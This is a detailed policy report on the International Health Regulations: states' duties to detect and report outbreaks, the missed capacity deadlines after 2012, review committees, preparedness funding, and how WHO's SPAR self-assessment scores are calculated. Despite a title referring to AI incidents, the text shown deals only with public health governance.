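# Core capacity duties under the International Health Regulations, unequal ability to detect emergencies, and the lesson for AI incidents

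## What the International Health Regulations require countries to be able to do

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the binding rules on how states detect, report and respond to health events that may cross borders. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted the present version in 2005 and amended it heavily in 2024. Most of these events are outbreaks of infectious disease, but the rules also cover toxic and radioactive contamination. States' two main duties are to tell WHO about events that could threaten other countries, and to build and maintain the surveillance, laboratories and staff needed to detect such events. These abilities are called core capacities in the IHR.

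Nearly every state in the world is a party to the IHR. There were 196 parties when the 2024 amendments took effect, according to the Ugandan newspaper New Vision, and Palestine joined in December 2025. The European Union is not a party, because only states can be, as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026) explains. The IHR were adopted by the World Health Assembly under Article 21 of WHO's constitution. Unlike a treaty, which binds only the states that ratify it, a regulation adopted this way binds every WHO member that does not reject it, or enter a reservation, before a set date. The number of parties is therefore weak evidence that each government decided it could afford the necessary laboratories.

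### Why the 2005 revision added a duty to build

The IHR began as the International Sanitary Regulations of 1951, which the Assembly renamed in 1969. They required states to report cases of a few named diseases, by the end only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In 2003 SARS, a new respiratory disease that was not on the list, spread between countries. The 2005 revision replaced the list with a duty to report any event that might amount to a "public health emergency of international concern", the formal alert that WHO's Director-General can declare.

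That change made reporting much harder. To report cholera, a ministry needs clinics that can recognise the disease, but to report anything unusual, it needs people in every district who know what is usual and will pass word upward when the numbers look wrong. The duty means little in a country without such people, so the revision gave every state a deadline for putting them in place.

A government may also report an outbreak late because it knows about it but keeps quiet. Berman and Sharma (2024), in *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations (77th WHA, 2024)*, note that a state that reports an outbreak risks closed borders and lost trade. South Africa suffered reputational and economic damage after it detected the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus. The duty to report addresses this reluctance, but it cannot make a government report an outbreak it doesn't know about,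 and the capacity duties exist for that case.

### From the first case to WHO

Detection starts in a village or a clinic. Annex 1 of the IHR, which lists the core capacities, requires each state to be able "to detect events involving disease or death above expected levels" for the time and place. This first step doesn't require identifying the disease, but it does require knowing the expected level, which in practice means keeping decent records of ordinary sickness and death.

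Community members and health workers then report to the local clinic or the responsible health staff, and the clinic reports to the district or directly to the national authorities, depending on how the country organises its health service. They must report "immediately" and should include any available information on symptoms, laboratory results, numbers of cases and deaths, and measures already taken. Where there is a district or provincial tier, its staff confirm the event, assess it immediately, and report it to the national authorities if it is urgent. An event is urgent if it has a serious impact on public health, or if it is unusual or unexpected and could spread widely.

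National officials must then be able to assess every urgent report within 48 hours. They use a flowchart in Annex 2 with four criteria: whether the event's impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread internationally, and whether it could well lead to travel or trade restrictions. If the event meets any two, the state must notify WHO. The state must also notify WHO of a few diseases, including smallpox, without applying these criteria.

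Under Article 6, a state must notify WHO "within 24 hours of assessment of public health information", through its National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can contact at any hour. The state must then keep sending details.

The only two numerical time limits apply to the last steps in this chain, assessment and notification. The steps before them must happen "immediately", except recognition, which has no time limit. Suppose a man in a remote district falls ill with an unfamiliar fever on 1 March, and the clinic treats him and the next dozen patients for malaria. On 12 April a nurse realises that far more people are dying than in a normal spring, and her report reaches the ministry on 14 April. The ministry has until 16 April to assess it and, if it uses the full 48 hours, until 17 April to notify WHO. By then the disease has had 47 days to spread, and the numerical limits have applied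 for only three of them. The ministry has met both limits, but neither would have started to run if the nurse had noticed nothing.

The first known patient of the West African Ebola epidemic fell ill in Guinea in December 2013, and Guinea notified WHO in March 2014. For most of that time, no official had recognised the disease as Ebola, so the 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO, which starts when a country has assessed the event, had not started.

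A state in that position has not missed any reporting deadline. It may have breached its duty to be able to detect outbreaks, but that is harder to prove, since even a country with good surveillance will occasionally miss one.

The IHR give WHO some other ways to learn of an event when a government does not notify it. Under Article 9, WHO may act on unofficial reports, and if it asks a state to verify one, Article 10 requires an initial reply within 24 hours. Other states must, as far as practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours if imported or exported cases give them evidence of a risk abroad. Article 8 covers consultation with WHO when a government has too little information to complete the flowchart; the 2024 amendments changed its wording from "may" to "should". These provisions help when a government is slow or reluctant, but they still depend on someone noticing the outbreak. In a country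 with weak surveillance, that may not happen until a traveller carries the disease abroad.

### What Annex 1 lists

Annex 1 divides the capacities by level of government. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision authorising Member States* (2024) shows the wording that the 2024 amendments added and removed, so readers can tell the original requirements from the newer ones.

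| Level | In the 2005 text | Added in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Local (community, primary clinic) | Detect unusual illness and death in all areas; report at once; start first control measures | Prepare those measures beforehand; arrange access to health services; involve communities |
| Intermediate (district, province) | Confirm and assess reported events; pass on urgent ones; support or carry out control measures | Support the local level in surveillance, field investigation, laboratory diagnosis, supplies and public communication |
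| National | Assess urgent reports within 48 hours; notify WHO; choose control measures; supply specialised staff, laboratory analysis and logistics; keep an emergency plan; do all this round the clock | Surveillance as a listed item of its own; guidance on treatment and infection control; access to health services and products; public communication, including on false information; coordination of the lower levels |

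The most demanding phrase in the annex is probably "in all areas within the territory". A state with an excellent hospital network in its capital but nothing in its border provinces does not meet that requirement. Elsewhere the annex is more lenient. States may use their existing structures, and a country without an intermediate tier can assign that tier's tasks to another level. Laboratory analysis may take place "domestically or through collaborating centres", so a small country does not need its own laboratory if it can collect samples and ship them abroad.

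A separate part of the annex covers the airports, ports and land crossings that a state designates. These need accessible medical care for sick travellers, trained inspectors, safe water and food, control of rats and insects as far as practicable, and a contingency plan for emergencies. The older sanitary conventions dealt mainly with such places, which are still the only setting where the annex sets out physical requirements in detail.

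Apart from the 48-hour deadline and the round-the-clock requirement, the annex describes functions and gives few quantities. It does not set a number of epidemiologists per million people, a turnaround time for laboratory tests or a maximum delay between a first case and its recognition. Two competent people could therefore disagree about whether a country can detect events "above expected levels". WHO and its members have since tried to quantify these capacities through a yearly self-assessment by each government (the State Party Self-Assessment Annual Report, or SPAR) and voluntary visits by outside experts (the Joint External Evaluation). Neither instrument is part of the annex or legally determines whether a state complies.

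### How firmly the articles bind

The annex has legal force through the articles that refer to it. Article 5, on surveillance, obliges each state to "develop, strengthen and maintain" the capacities to detect, assess, notify and report events. Article 13 uses the same verbs for the capacity to respond "promptly and effectively". The sentences that impose these duties use the word "shall" and make no exception for poor states.

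Each state had two years from the entry into force of the IHR to assess its existing capacities, and five years to have the required capacities in place. *International Health Regulations (2005)*, from Bahrain's Ministry of Health, dates the entry into force to 15 June 2007, which puts the main deadline in June 2012 for most states. A state could obtain two more years by reporting a "justified need" and an implementation plan. A further extension of up to two years required "exceptional circumstances", a new plan and a decision by the Director-General. The last possible date for an original party was therefore around the middle of 2016. Many states missed these deadlines.

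Article 44, on assistance, is much less strict. States "undertake to collaborate with each other, to the extent possible" in detecting events, providing technical support and finding money for developing countries. WHO must also help on request, to the extent possible. A poor state must therefore have a working surveillance system by a set deadline, but no rich state owes it any particular sum towards one. Berman and Sharma regard the cost of building up health systems as the main barrier to preparedness. If they are right, the IHR put the stricter duty on the states least able to meet it and require less of those that could pay.

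Under Article 54, states and the Director-General "shall report to the Health Assembly" on implementation, in whatever way the Assembly decides. The article gives WHO no right to inspect a country's surveillance system, and under Article 44 WHO helps evaluate core capacities only when the state requests it. States in a dispute over the IHR are to negotiate, may refer the dispute to the Director-General, and go to arbitration only if they have accepted it. New Vision reports that under the amended rules WHO serves as secretariat and has no authority to compel countries to act.

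### What the 2024 amendments changed

The COVID-19 pandemic prompted the revision. The United States proposed a package of amendments in January 2022, and proposals from other states brought the total to more than 300. The Assembly adopted a much smaller set by consensus on 1 June 2024, and it took effect on 19 September 2025.

States must now be able to "prevent" events as well as detect and report them (Article 5), and to "prevent" and "prepare for" emergencies as well as respond to them (Article 13). The duty to respond now expressly covers "fragile and humanitarian settings", which include places at war, and pandemic emergencies, a new highest level of alert. Each state must also have a National IHR Authority to coordinate implementation at home. Previously, the only national body the IHR required for their administration was the Focal Point, which communicates with WHO.

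This may not amount to much prevention. Berman and Sharma call work on the causes of outbreaks, such as watching for pathogens that pass from animals to people, "deep prevention", and they count its absence among the main shortcomings of the 2005 text. The items added to Annex 1 mostly concern access to care, supplies, public communication and coordination between levels. None of the three lists includes surveillance of animals. The European Union and the United States had also wanted to oblige countries to share the genetic sequences of pathogens with WHO. African states refused unless the IHR included a mechanism for sharing the benefits, and the proposal failed.

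The amendments changed the duties on detection less than their length suggests. The local duty to detect unusual illness and death is worded as before, and so are the 48-hour and 24-hour limits. The main addition is that district and national authorities must now support local staff in surveillance, field investigation and laboratory work. That could matter a good deal where a clinic suspects a problem but lacks the means to investigate it. In *New Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, Munoz Tellez (2025) noted that WHO still had to update its assessment processes to reflect the amendments.

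Under the amended Article 44, states "shall maintain or increase domestic funding, as necessary", subject to applicable law and available resources, and shall collaborate to make existing funds more responsive to developing countries. A new Article 44 bis creates a Coordinating Financial Mechanism to analyse funding gaps, list funding sources, help states apply for money and attract voluntary contributions. Developing countries had asked for a new fund, but the mechanism coordinates existing ones, and no state has to pay into it. Berman and Sharma expect the money to be unpredictable for that reason, and compare the arrangement with WHO's budget, nearly 80% of which comes from voluntary contributions.

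The amendments also set up a committee of all the states parties to promote implementation. An earlier draft proposed an "Implementation and Compliance Committee", but negotiators deleted the references to compliance. Article 54 bis now describes the committee as "facilitative and consultative in nature only" and as non-punitive. It must meet at least once every two years. Berman and Sharma judge that it "lacks teeth", though they allow that regular exchange among governments could strengthen capacities over time. Their assessment seems fair. A state that could not afford to build a laboratory will get more from a forum where it can say so than from a reprimand, but the committee can do little about a government that prefers to spend its money elsewhere.

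WHO (2026) scheduled the committee's first meeting for 31 August to 2 September 2026. In *WHO*, a briefing for the advocacy group Third World Network, Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026) criticised the draft rules circulated before the meeting for leaving out oversight of WHO's own work and giving states no defined part in running the financial mechanism. The underlying dispute is about what the capacities are for. They say that donors have favoured surveillance and information-sharing, which also protect the donors, over treatment and medical supplies, and that developing countries wanted the new mechanism to correct this. A government has less reason to invest in early warning if it expects its warnings to bring border closures and no vaccines.

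Eleven states rejected the amendments and remain bound by the earlier text, including its capacity duties. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have had political reasons, chiefly worries about sovereignty. The other seven cited the need for parliamentary approval and could withdraw their rejections later. The number of rejecting states is more certain than their identity. The European Commission's July 2026 list of rejecting EU members includes Slovakia but not Germany, while an earlier count includes Germany but not Slovakia. Iran and New Zealand had rejected a 2022 amendment that shortened the waiting period for later amendments, so their start date was a year later, on 19 September 2026.

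### Whether the new capacities have a new deadline

On the plainest reading, the amendments do not give states a new five-year period to develop their core capacities. The amended Article 5 still allows "five years from the entry into force of these Regulations", and for most states that period ended in June 2012. The European Commission's annex shows that the drafters inserted "prevent" and changed "capacity" to "capacities" in the same sentence but left the five-year clause alone. Article 59 also treats the entry into force of "these Regulations" and of "an amendment" as separate events with separate waiting periods, so it is awkward to read the phrase in Article 5 as covering the entry into force of an amendment.

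Under Article 59, a state that cannot adjust its laws and administrative arrangements in time may declare this and take up to twelve months after the amendment enters into force to finish the changes. This grace period might cover designating a National IHR Authority, but it would hardly cover training field investigators for every province.

So a state that accepted the amendments apparently owed the added capacities on 19 September 2025, the day the amendments became binding, even though the five-year period for building them had ended in 2012. The amended IHR contain no wording that gives existing parties more time. New parties do get five years, because the period runs from entry into force "for that State Party", and Palestine is the obvious example. A government could argue that a duty which did not exist in 2012 cannot have fallen due then, and that the five years for the new items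 must therefore run to September 2030. That is a decent argument on grounds of fairness, and it would be unsurprising if states acted as though it were correct.

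## Missed deadlines and the official reviews that explained them

Most states missed the 2012 deadline for building their core capacities, and most of those granted an extension missed the 2014 deadline as well. In June 2012, only about a fifth of the parties told WHO that they had the required capacities, and more than 100 obtained a two-year extension. Of the 193 states in WHO's November 2014 count, 64 (33%) said they had met the requirements, 81 had asked for a second extension, to June 2016, and 48 had not told WHO their status. *Assessing countries capacity for public health emergencies preparedness and response* (Ndoungué Fossouo, Mouiche and colleagues, 2020), a study led from Cameroon's health ministry, put compliance in 2014 slightly lower, at about 30%.

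Governments reported these figures themselves. A government that said it had met the standard had nothing more to file, while one that wanted an extension had to justify it and submit a plan, so some of the 64 probably overstated their capacities. The states that did not respond make the true number harder to estimate, since a few of them may have had good surveillance but a ministry that was slow to reply. If the counts are accurate, about a dozen states a year reached the standard between 2012 and 2014. At that pace, the other 129 would have needed until about 2025.

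There seems to be no comparable count for June 2016, when the second extension ran out. WHO had already begun to assess states differently. In February 2016 it published the tool for the Joint External Evaluation, in which visiting and national experts grade each capacity from 1 to 5, so a state could now get credit for a partly developed capacity. Since mid-2016, any state that lacks a required capacity has been overdue in meeting its obligation, with no procedure for getting more time.

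Cameroon held its evaluation in September 2017, fifteen months after the last possible deadline. Ndoungué Fossouo and colleagues report that the country scored below 3 on 34 of the 48 indicators, which means it had no capacity or limited capacity in those areas.

### Four reviews and what became of their advice

WHO's Director-General can convene a review committee, a panel of outside experts, to advise on how the IHR are working. Four of these committees dealt with the core capacities at length, two after an epidemic and two during one.

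The 2011 committee that reviewed the 2009 influenza pandemic had results from a WHO questionnaire answered by 128 of the 194 parties. Only 58% of these had a national plan for building the capacities, and about 10% said they had built them fully. The committee concluded that the world was not on course to finish on time, so WHO and its members knew a year in advance that most states would miss the deadline.

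The committee that reported in 2015 met in November 2014, while Ebola was spreading in West Africa, to advise on the second extensions. It attributed the delays to Focal Points who lacked the authority to get things done, other ministries that saw the IHR as the health ministry's business, high staff turnover, armed conflict, and little national investment. It also thought the extension procedure had drawn attention to dates and away from capacities. The committee advised the Director-General to grant the extensions and said countries should treat building capacities as a continuing process.

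In 2016 another committee reviewed the Ebola epidemic itself. It blamed poor implementation of the IHR, found the text sound and advised against reopening it. The 2021 committee on COVID-19 reached much the same view of the text. It found that states' failure to comply with some of their obligations, particularly on preparedness, had helped turn COVID-19 into a long global emergency.

| Committee | Recommendation | What happened |
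|---|---|---|
| 2011 | A reserve workforce for emergencies | WHO launched the Global Health Emergency Corps in 2023 |
| 2011 | A contingency fund for emergencies | WHO set one up in 2015 |
| 2015 | Outside evaluation alongside self-assessment | Joint External Evaluation from 2016, voluntary |
| 2016 | A global plan for preparedness | The Assembly adopted a five-year plan in 2018 |
| 2016 | An alert level below the international emergency | States rejected a similar proposal in the 2024 amendments and added a higher level |
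| 2021 | Regular review of every state by its peers | Universal Health and Preparedness Review, voluntary |
| 2021 | A national authority responsible for the IHR | Binding since September 2025 for states that accepted the amendments |

When a committee asked WHO to create something, WHO generally did, though sometimes more than a decade later. Proposals that required governments to spend money or accept scrutiny mostly became voluntary. WHO's *Strengthening the global architecture for health emergency prevention, preparedness, response and resilience* (2025) gives figures for several of these schemes. Eleven countries had carried out the Universal Health and Preparedness Review by May 2025, and three of them (the Central African Republic, Portugal and Thailand) had gone through the first global peer review. Outside evaluations have been more frequent, with 21 in 2024 alone. The contingency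 fund paid out US$51.5 million for 28 emergencies that year but took in only US$22 million from 12 donors, a gap it cannot sustain for long.

The committees mainly advised governments to build the capacities faster, and repeating this advice for a decade seems to have done little. Their agreement that the text was sound also deserves some caution, because the Director-General picks the members from a standing list of IHR experts. Such experts are perhaps more likely to conclude that governments should try harder than that the IHR require too much.

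### What preparedness costs and who is paying

WHO and the World Bank estimate that the world needs about US$30 billion a year to prepare for and respond to health emergencies, about US$10 billion of which is unfunded. In its 2024 report, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent body the two organisations set up in 2018, called for a yearly increase of the same amount.

US$30 billion is a little under US$4 for each of the world's roughly 8 billion people. In a speech published by WHO (2026), the Director-General said the COVID-19 pandemic cost the world economy over US$10 trillion. That would cover the missing US$10 billion a year for a thousand years. The comparison overstates the case for preparedness, because nobody knows how much of the loss better surveillance would have prevented. But preparedness would pay for itself if it prevented even a small part of the losses from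 one such pandemic per century.

Everyone benefits from these capacities, but individual finance ministries have to pay for them. Governments in the poorest countries spend roughly ten dollars per person on health each year. If detection and response cost them even half the world average, that would take about a fifth of their health budget. The capacities are therefore expensive for many of the countries that lack them, even though they are cheap for the world as a whole.

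The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, is supposed to help with this by making grants to poorer countries for surveillance, laboratories and health workers. In its first round, countries asked for about US$2.5 billion and the fund awarded US$338 million, less than a seventh of that. By May 2025 WHO was supporting 41 of the fund's projects, with a total allocation of US$427 million, and the fund was preparing a third round of US$500 million. Even if the fund awarded US$500 million every year, it would cover a twentieth of the gap.

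Meanwhile the rest of health aid has shrunk. In November 2025 WHO projected that external health aid that year would be 30% to 40% below its 2023 level. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, put the 2025 total at about US$39 billion, down from nearly US$50 billion a year earlier. Most of this money pays for things like HIV drugs and vaccines, but the cuts also affect surveillance because the clinics, laboratories and staff that deliver these services often do surveillance too.

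Further cuts followed in 2026. Health Policy Watch reports that Britain is reducing its whole aid budget, including health, from £13.7 billion to about £9.2 billion over several years. International Health Policies' *IHP news 895* (2026), a newsletter from the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp, reports that Germany halved its yearly contribution to WHO's pandemic intelligence hub in Berlin, which looks for early signs of outbreaks, from €30 million to €15 million. It also cites a calculation by two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and Partners In Health, that the United States planned to cut its health spending in 18 countries by 59%, or about US$2 billion, by 2030.

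In May 2025 WHO's members approved a 20% rise in their compulsory contributions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The International Monetary Fund has also begun to build preparedness into its lending, starting with Jordan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. But governments still find money more readily once an outbreak is under way, and even then they don't provide enough. In September 2026 the response to the Congo's Ebola epidemic was US$1.1 billion short, more than twice the US$427 million in Pandemic Fund allocations that WHO had reported the year before.

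### Why states missed the deadlines

Lack of money must explain much of the delay, but not all of it, because states short only of money would have finished the cheap items first. Cameroon got the lowest possible median score for national legislation, policy and financing. It had no national plan covering all kinds of emergency, and its emergency operations centre lacked written plans and procedures. These things take skilled staff and ministerial attention, but they cost far less than a laboratory. Cameroon did have laboratories that could test for priority diseases, but it had no lasting system for transporting samples to them. One possible reason is that a donor can buy equipment once, but somebody has to pay a courier every week.

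Vague standards are a weaker explanation for the missed deadlines. The annex gives few quantities, which makes it hard for a minister to cost the work or know when it is finished. But vagueness should also make it easy to claim compliance, so if it had been the main problem, one would expect many states to have done so, with a lot of argument about whether they deserved it. Two-thirds of states did not claim compliance in 2014. Vagueness probably did more to make the counts of compliant states unreliable than to keep states from building the capacities.

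The effect of having no penalty is hard to test, because no state faces one and so there is no comparison group. The best indirect evidence is the group of 48 states that had not told WHO where they stood. A government that wanted the capacities but lacked the funds had good reason to request an extension, which required only a letter and a plan. Silence suggests that the deadline didn't matter much to anyone with the power to act on it, although a country at war might have failed to answer for other reasons. Other governments have not pushed for compliance either. According to WHO (2026), delegates "noted" the yearly report on implementing the IHR when it came before the World Health Assembly in May 2026.

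Penalties would not necessarily have worked. Fining a poor country or restricting its trade would take away money it needs for surveillance. Penalties would also give governments a reason to lie, and their 2014 answers may have been frank partly because they faced no penalty for admitting failure.

Article 44 gives poor states little basis for demanding help because it makes no particular donor responsible. A donor can withdraw from a surveillance programme without breaching any specific obligation, and the recent aid cuts show how little a poor country can rely on the article. The queue for Pandemic Fund grants suggests that many governments wanted help and would have used a stronger right to it. But applying for a grant takes little effort, and some applicants might have spent little of their own money whatever the rules had been.

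Governments may also have had more urgent health problems. Cameroon has had about 40 measles outbreaks a year, and 44 cholera outbreaks between 1971 and 2015. Its stronger capacities are the ones that help with ordinary illness, as we would expect if officials put that first. Ndoungué Fossouo and colleagues found demonstrated capacity in laboratory testing for priority diseases and in surveillance based on patients' symptoms. They found very little at the country's 35 official airports, ports and land crossings, or for chemical accidents. The pattern is similar elsewhere. Immunisation is the area where most evaluated countries had lasting capacity, while antimicrobial resistance and biosafety were among the weakest areas.

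That fits the priorities explanation, but it also fits the money explanation, because donors have funded immunisation on a large scale for decades and have shown less interest in border posts. We cannot tell from Cameroon's scores whether they reflect what the government wanted or what its donors would fund. It would also be wrong to call the government's choice negligent. A million dollars spent on measles vaccine will save local children this year, while the same amount spent on detecting unknown diseases may produce nothing visible for a decade, and most of the benefit may then go to other countries.

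On this evidence, lack of money and the lack of any firm claim to assistance probably explain most of the shortfall in the poorest countries. They don't explain as well why governments left plans unwritten and letters unanswered. Competing priorities and the absence of consequences seem more important in those cases, especially in combination, because a government will naturally put off a duty that mainly protects foreigners if nothing happens when it delays.

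### Whether the standard was realistic

One can argue that the standard itself was at fault. Four-fifths of the parties missed the deadline and two-thirds still had not met it two years later, so it would be strange to blame only the parties. States had five years to provide detection "in all areas" of their territory and response around the clock, with no dedicated fund. An advanced course for a field epidemiologist takes about two years, and a country needs teachers, salaries and posts before the first class can start. The 2011 committee could see that the timetable was failing, and the 2015 committee described the work as a continuing process, which comes close to admitting that a fixed deadline made little sense.

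The all-or-nothing test further reduced the number of states that counted as compliant. WHO monitored 13 areas, including surveillance, laboratories, border points and chemical events. If a state had a 90% chance of meeting the standard in each area, and these chances were independent, it would have about a 25% chance (0.9^13) of meeting all 13. The real effect is smaller because countries that are strong in one area tend to be strong in the others. Still, states that fell short could have had a lot of useful capacity, which the 2012 and 2014 counts leave out.

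The evidence against the deadline is much stronger than the evidence against the standard itself. Nothing in the annex is technically beyond a poor country. States may use existing structures and foreign laboratories, and many of the items are plans, procedures and clear lines of responsibility. The rest would cost under US$4 a person, which the world could easily afford. The standard was unrealistic for a country such as Cameroon because the timetable was short and nobody had to provide assistance, and states could have changed either condition.

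Defenders of the deadline can also argue that it was useful even though most states missed it. It produced the counts, and the poor results led to outside evaluations and gave health ministries evidence to show their finance ministries and donors. This seems right, though the benefit came late. A graded timetable, with an early date for basic detection and later dates for border posts and chemical accidents, would probably have created the same pressure and a more informative record.

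In 2024 governments agreed by consensus to lengthen the list of required capacities, and they left the expired five-year clause unchanged. They probably would not have added requirements if they had thought the existing standard was impossible to meet. They may have felt safe adding them because they did not expect anyone to enforce them.

### What the new bodies have done since September 2025

Neither the implementation committee nor the Coordinating Financial Mechanism could do much in its first year. The amended IHR required the committee to adopt the mechanism's terms of reference and operating arrangements by consensus at its first meeting. International Health Policies reported that this meeting took place from 31 August to 2 September 2026. The mechanism therefore existed in law without operating rules for more than eleven months after the amendments took effect.

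Preparations ran late. On 20 July 2026, six weeks before the meeting, the European Commission noted that no proposal for any of the terms of reference was available. The drafts that WHO then circulated left a lot undecided. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar describe a nine-paragraph text for the financial mechanism, under which WHO's secretariat would convene meetings, but which did not specify who would attend or how they would reach decisions. The committee would have an expert subcommittee for technical advice, whose members the committee's chair and vice-chair would choose from WHO's existing lists of experts with the secretariat's help. The draft left the number of members blank and allowed the subcommittee to report by presentation, without having to publish anything.

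The IHR required the committee to settle how the mechanism would be governed, and the short drafts hardly do that, because they don't identify the decision-makers. Keeping the drafts short had an advantage, since nearly 200 governments had to agree by consensus in three days and detailed rules would have given them more to disagree about. But the omission matters to poor states because whoever runs the mechanism will influence whether donors hear first about their laboratories, border posts or medicine shortages.

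The draft for the committee itself was more specific. States would compare how they cooperate on core capacities, what legal powers their national authorities have, and how they plan and pay for capacities over the long term. This would suit a government that wants to improve but lacks examples to copy. It is less clear what the committee adopted, or whether any country has yet received money through the mechanism.

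Three weeks later, on 25 September 2026, governments met at the United Nations to consider a declaration on pandemics that would commit them, among other things, to building local and national capacities. In 2005 they had already accepted a binding duty to do much the same. WHO's Director-General asked in his speech whether the world was better prepared than before COVID-19, and answered "Yes and no."

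The financial mechanism is also meant to serve the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that the Assembly adopted in May 2025. The treaty might eventually bring the mechanism more donors, but states cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the vaccines and drugs developed from them, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), negotiators were still working on the annex in November 2026 and hoped to have it ready for the Assembly in May 2027.

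## What countries report about themselves

Almost every government grades its own core capacities once a year and sends the scores to WHO on the SPAR form. The World Health Assembly decided in 2008 that states should report annually. According to the UN Statistics Division's *Extended Report 2026 Goal 3* (2026), 195 of the 196 parties submitted a report for 2024. The UN also uses the scores to track preparedness under its Sustainable Development Goals for 2030.

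### Who fills in the form

The National IHR Focal Point, or another official the government designates, enters the answers on a WHO website. States fill in the form between mid-year and the end of the following February, and WHO summarises the results for the Assembly in May.

WHO's *State Party Self-Assessment Annual Reporting Tool* (2021) contains the questions and scoring rules. Officials first state whether one person or several sectors compiled the report, and whether they consulted each other by email or in meetings. One official may complete the whole form alone. Several sectors contributed to 73% of the 2024 reports, but apparently not to those from about 53 countries. The lack of input from other sectors probably matters most for subjects such as radiation emergencies, because in most countries the responsible experts work outside the health ministry.

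Some governments prepare their reports more carefully. In Angola, representatives of several sectors spent two days going through the country's 2025 report with technical support from WHO, according to the EU-Africa Chamber of Commerce's *Angola strengthens health security with advances in compliance with International Health Regulations*. WHO also reviews the reports it receives with its regional and country offices, and its website flags likely data-entry errors. These checks can catch slips and misunderstandings, but each government still chooses its own scores.

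### How levels become percentages

SPAR divides 15 capacities into 35 indicators. Laboratories have five indicators and surveillance has two, while food safety, animal-borne diseases, chemical events and radiation emergencies have one each. Officials choose one of five levels for each indicator.

The levels for early warning surveillance are typical. At Level 1, national guidelines do not exist or are still being prepared. At Level 2, the country has written them but does not apply them, and reporting is not systematic. At Level 3, national authorities apply the guidelines and the system provides immediate and weekly reports. Level 4 extends this to districts or provinces. Level 5 extends it to the local level and adds regular review and improvement.

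A state must meet every requirement of one level before it can claim the next. In WHO's example, a country that meets all of Levels 1, 3, 4 and 5 but only part of Level 2 must choose Level 1.

Two formulas then turn levels into percentages:

- Indicator score = level ÷ 5 × 100, so Level 3 gives 60%.
- Capacity score = the average of its indicator scores, so one indicator at Level 3 and one at Level 4 give 70%.

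The overall score appears to be the plain average of the 15 capacity scores. The 2024 world averages for the 15 capacities have a mean of 64.1, which matches the published overall figure of 64, whereas weighting all 35 indicators equally would give 65.5. The five laboratory indicators together therefore count as much as the single radiation indicator. Moving up one level on the radiation indicator adds 1.3 points to a country's overall score, compared with less than 0.3 for a laboratory indicator.

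The percentages also look better than they should, because the lowest level scores 20%. A country with no surveillance guidelines gets 20% for that indicator, and only a blank answer scores zero. Level 3, the middle of the scale, scores 60%. If Level 1 counted as 0% and Level 5 as 100%, the world average would fall from 64% to 55%, and the average for the least developed countries would fall from 49% to 36%.

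### How a good average can hide a weak laboratory

Suppose a country chooses Level 4 for every indicator in 13 of the capacities but is weak in surveillance and laboratories.

| Capacity | Levels chosen | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 1, 2 | (20 + 40) ÷ 2 | 30% |
| Laboratories | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 | (20 + 40 + 20 + 40 + 20) ÷ 5 | 28% |
| Each of the other 13 | all 4 | | 80% |
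| Overall | | (30 + 28 + 13 × 80) ÷ 15 | 73% |

This country has no surveillance guidelines in force and has not put its written procedure for handling detected events into practice. Districts have no regular way to send samples to the national laboratories, which can test for antibodies but cannot run the genetic tests that identify most new viruses. The country would struggle to recognise an unfamiliar disease, yet it scores nine points above the world average. Even a country at Level 1 on both surveillance indicators would score 95% if it were at Level 5 on everything else.

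The same thing can happen within a single capacity. A country at Level 5 on four laboratory indicators and Level 1 on transporting samples would score 84% for laboratories. Cameroon, which lacked a lasting system for transporting samples, had a milder version of this problem.

A country's lowest relevant indicator is probably a better guide to its ability to detect an outbreak than its average score, because the steps in detection mostly can't substitute for one another. A laboratory cannot test a sample that never arrives, and a good plan for radiation emergencies doesn't help, though it raises the average.

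### Three instruments since 2010

From 2010 to 2017, WHO sent Focal Points a yes/no questionnaire. All 196 parties used it at least once, according to *IHR (2005)*, WHO's page introducing its replacement, SPAR. A country's score was the percentage of listed items it had. WHO introduced the first edition of SPAR in 2018, following the 2015 review committee's advice, with 13 capacities, 24 indicators and the five levels. The 2021 edition, revised in light of the COVID-19 pandemic, has the current 15 capacities and 35 indicators.

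The UN Statistics Division's *Statistical Annex I and II* (2026) gives the world averages, in percent, under all three.

| Year | Instrument | Overall | Surveillance | Laboratories | Staff | Least developed countries, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Questionnaire | 58 | 63 | 66 | 42 | 42 |
| 2015 | Questionnaire | 76 | 88 | 84 | 65 | 59 |
| 2018 | SPAR, first edition | 61 | 71 | 70 | 63 | 41 |
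| 2020 | SPAR, first edition | 65 | 76 | 74 | 64 | 48 |
| 2021 | SPAR, second edition | 64 | 81 | 72 | 59 | 49 |
| 2022 | SPAR, second edition | 66 | 83 | 74 | 60 | 51 |
| 2024 | SPAR, second edition | 64 | 80 | 70 | 59 | 49 |

Between 2015 and 2018 the overall average fell by 15 points, and the average for the least developed countries fell by 18. The world is very unlikely to have lost that much capacity in three years, and the change in scoring could easily account for the drop. For example, if an area has ten required items, two at each of five levels, a country missing only one Level 2 item would score 90% on a checklist. If it had to complete each level before claiming the next, it would stay at Level 1 and score 20%.

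The 2021 edition caused smaller breaks. It made financing and infection control separate capacities, and raised the number of laboratory indicators from three to five by adding quality standards and a national diagnostic network. It also introduced indicators for gender equality in emergencies, promoting the IHR within government, and extra staff during a crisis. "Legislation and financing" averaged 66% in 2020. In 2021, the new legal capacity averaged 52% and financing 62%. The legal capacity now includes the gender indicator, so its score partly reflects a question governments had not been asked before.

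The two surveillance indicators kept their names in 2021, but the average surveillance score rose by five points in a year. Pandemic spending may have improved surveillance, but some of the increase could also have come from changes in the wording of the levels or in which countries reported. We can't tell from the averages how much each contributed.

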